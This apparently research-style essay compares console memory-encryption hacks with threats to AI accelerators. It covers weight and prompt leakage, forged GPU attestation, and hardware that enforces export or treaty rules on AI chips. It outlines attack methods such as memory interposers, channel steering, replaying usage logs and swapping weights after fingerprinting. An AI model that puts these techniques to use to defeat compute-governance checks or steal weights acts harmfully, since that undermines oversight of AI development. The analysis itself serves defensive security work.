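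TEE.fail extended the passive method to DDR5, the current type of server memory. The interposer could watch only one memory channel, but Intel's protections require a machine with at least 16. Chuang and colleagues worked out which addresses went to which channel and modified the operating system so that the data they wanted went to theirs. They also kept flushing the cache, so that the processor had to fetch the data from memory again, and paused the protected program at exact moments to match its steps with the recording. Team Twiizers had got around a narrow view of the Wii's memory in much the same way, by changing which part they could see. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes and points out that the attacker must control the operating system's kernel, which the machine's owner can do.

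### What the missing protections contributed

All three attacks relied on deterministic encryption, without which WireTap's dictionary would have been useless. WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality, whereas Battering RAM mostly breaks integrity (The Hacker News, 2025). Battering RAM could replay old ciphertext because the processors had no version counter or check value to reveal the replay.

The two weaknesses need different repairs. Intel recommends a mode with cryptographic integrity checks to counter address tricks like Battering RAM's. Fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have this mode, but the Intel processors that Battering RAM attacked were third-generation. The mode would not stop a passive interposer from comparing ciphertexts. Preventing that requires encryption that changes with every write. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot add this to existing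 processors, so the owners of these servers are in the same position as Sony was with the PlayStation 3's memory bus.

Deterministic encryption would protect model weights better than it protects keys. A 16-byte block of weights has 2^128 possible values, too many for an attacker to compile into a dictionary, and the GPU writes each block only once. An attacker who only observes memory traffic would therefore learn very little about the weights, even with the low-overhead encryption that AMD and Intel use.

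Prompts are more vulnerable. A language model turns each token into numbers by looking it up in a table with perhaps 100,000 entries, which resembles the lookups that Chuang and colleagues exploited. The attacker may not need the ciphertext, because ordinary memory must receive addresses unencrypted. Lee and colleagues inferred a program's secrets from such addresses. If the lookups reach memory instead of the GPU's cache, the address alone reveals which token the model is reading. A maker that wanted to hide users' prompts from someone monitoring the memory bus would need more than encryption.

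Tampering with memory can also let an attacker read it. Battering RAM read protected memory by first redirecting accesses to it. Miceli took over the Xbox 360 through memory that was encrypted but not checked for tampering, and could then have read anything. An accelerator that encrypts its weights but does not check the code and page tables that control access to them would be vulnerable in the same way.

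### In a developer's own data centre

A developer that trains and runs a model in its own building owns the weights and the machines, and controls who can reach them. Sakurai notes that these attacks require someone to install an interposer, which makes tightly guarded data centres more resistant. A few minutes could be enough to install one on a memory module in a slot, so guards can't be the only defence for the servers' main memory. Opening a GPU package without stopping the GPU takes much longer and is difficult to do unnoticed where other people are working.

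Encrypting HBM is a low priority here. The developer should first address employees and intruders who copy the weights through software, and then unencrypted links and memory modules, which are easier to tap than HBM. Accelerators that are retired or sent out for repair pose less risk than discarded disks, which keep their data for years, because the weights are gone from an accelerator's DRAM by the time it arrives.

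The best argument for encrypting accelerator memory anyway is that a company cannot add an encryption engine to chips it has already bought, and attacks get cheaper while the chips are in use. The cost of tapping server memory fell more than a hundredfold in about six years. HBM is much harder to tap to begin with, and no comparable figures exist for it, so this argument supports encryption as a precaution if it is cheap, but does not show that an attack is near.

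### On rented and co-located machines

A developer may also rent accelerators from a cloud company, or place its own in a building that someone else runs. The people with physical access then work for another company, and the developer has to decide from a distance whether to send its weights there. Large cloud companies have guards and a reputation to lose, but a small provider may have neither.

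Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) points out that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks, yet customers have often bought it to protect against them. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain projects that let anyone join with a machine anywhere, as long as the processor's attestation looks valid. They used stolen keys to defeat the protection of some of these projects, including one that handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month.

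The researchers' most important result for AI was an attack on NVIDIA's confidential computing, which needs a protected virtual machine on the main processor. They could forge the evidence for that virtual machine, and they could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chatbot's interface with no protection while it passed NVIDIA's check. A developer who trusted that check could have sent its weights to an ordinary server, whose owner could have copied them. Encrypted HBM would not have prevented this, because the attack did not involve the GPU's memory.

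First, the main processor needs memory encryption that doesn't produce the same ciphertext every time it encrypts the same data, and the GPU's attestation has to be tied to the machine that presents it. Until new processors arrive, customers can check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues suggest either verifying that the hardware is in a secure cloud building or accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. Intel similarly suggests that cloud companies show which processors they control. These checks require customers to trust the building's operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

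An accelerator in a rented server with GDDR on its circuit board, outside the package, faces the same threat as a console, and NVIDIA is right to encrypt that memory. The case for encrypting HBM in a rented server is weaker, but it is still stronger than in a developer's own building, because a dishonest operator could take the accelerator to a laboratory, restore its power and cooling there, and wait for the customer's software to load the weights again.

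### In the hands of a party that must not tamper

Governments might one day rely on chips that enforce rules against their holders. An exported chip could stop running if smuggled into a forbidden country. Under a treaty, chips could report how much computation a state had used for training. The holder would have private access to the chips for years and a strong reason to cheat, which makes this setting the closest to a console. The console record is discouraging. According to Chen, every console since the first Atari had been modified for piracy until the Xbox One and PlayStation 4, and hackers have since broken into both.

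N is large here too. Suppose that a country holds restricted chips and that removing the restriction is worth $30,000 per chip. If the country spends $100 million on research and $1,000 on modifying each chip, it breaks even after about 3,450 chips. If the modification costs $31,000 per chip, because technicians have to open every package and ruin some of them, the country never breaks even. Microsoft used this calculation, which favours defences that make each chip laborious to attack. But a state that can't buy more chips legally may value each one far above its price, and unlike Xbox owners it can afford a semiconductor laboratory.

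The data that needs protection is also different. The holder may own the weights and so have no need to steal them, but the maker has to protect the licence, the usage records and the code that enforces the rules. If a record in memory shows that a chip has used up its allowance, the holder has a reason to replace it with last month's copy. Because of this risk of replay, integrity and freshness matter more here than secrecy. The Xbox 360's approach would fit quite well, since a licence and a log take up much less than the 4 MB it could check. A maker could also keep both entirely on the die.

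Checking a small region of memory is not enough if a treaty also requires proof of which model a chip trained. The chip would have to compute a fingerprint of the weights in its HBM. A holder who could alter the memory could have the chip fingerprint one set of weights and then train another. Preventing this would require integrity protection for all of the HBM, which would take gigabytes of check values.

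*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies the joins inside an accelerator as weak points, including those between the compute dies, the memory dies and the silicon slab that connects them. An attacker might separate and reassemble these parts without altering the main chip. NVIDIA's reasons for trusting the inside of the package are weakest against such an attacker. The paper also describes a protective enclosure that needs no battery. The chip derives a key from the enclosure's physical properties, so breaking the enclosure destroys the key.

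Other proposals would spend the money on different protections. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would put thousands of small security blocks on each accelerator, so that an attacker has to bypass every one without damaging the chip, whereas Bliss needed to defeat only one boot ROM. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers separate verification hardware, because improving the AI chip's security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole chip. A separate device could be slow and easy to cool, which would remove the main objections to full integrity checks and a sealed enclosure.

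Interviews for the same paper suggest that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to test their products. Hobbyists test game consoles whether or not the makers want it, and the public learns the results. But few people outside large companies can afford to ruin a rack of accelerators, so if no one has publicly broken an accelerator chip, that may only be because few have tried.

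### Who has compared games with AI chips?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has used a gaming example to argue for rules built into AI chips. CNAS (2024) noted in January that many multiplayer games use a Trusted Platform Module, a small security component in PCs, to prevent cheating. It proposed that AI chips could likewise prove facts about their use, such as the amount of computation or the data in a training run, without secret monitoring. That December, CNAS repeated the example in a discussion of chip smuggling and export controls, and also cited the security module in Apple's phones. It warned that some designs would be undesirable.

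The example shows that millions of people accept such hardware in machines they own. It is weaker evidence that the hardware can resist attack. States have a stronger incentive to defeat an export control than cheats have to defeat the module, because they would gain computing power rather than an advantage in a game, and may never face a penalty, whereas cheats risk a banned account. The module also works mainly by attesting to the PC's software, and TEE.fail showed how someone with a memory tap can steal the keys used to sign such attestations.

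Help Net Security's *Inside console security* draws directly on consoles as a model for PCs and business computers. It traces AMD's security processor partly to a component used in the Xbox One and PlayStation 4. It also suggests that businesses could adopt the kind of security processor that guards the encrypted drives of newer consoles, as well as execute-only memory, which lets a processor run code but not read it as data. Neither CNAS nor Help Net Security discusses whether an accelerator should encrypt its memory as a console does.
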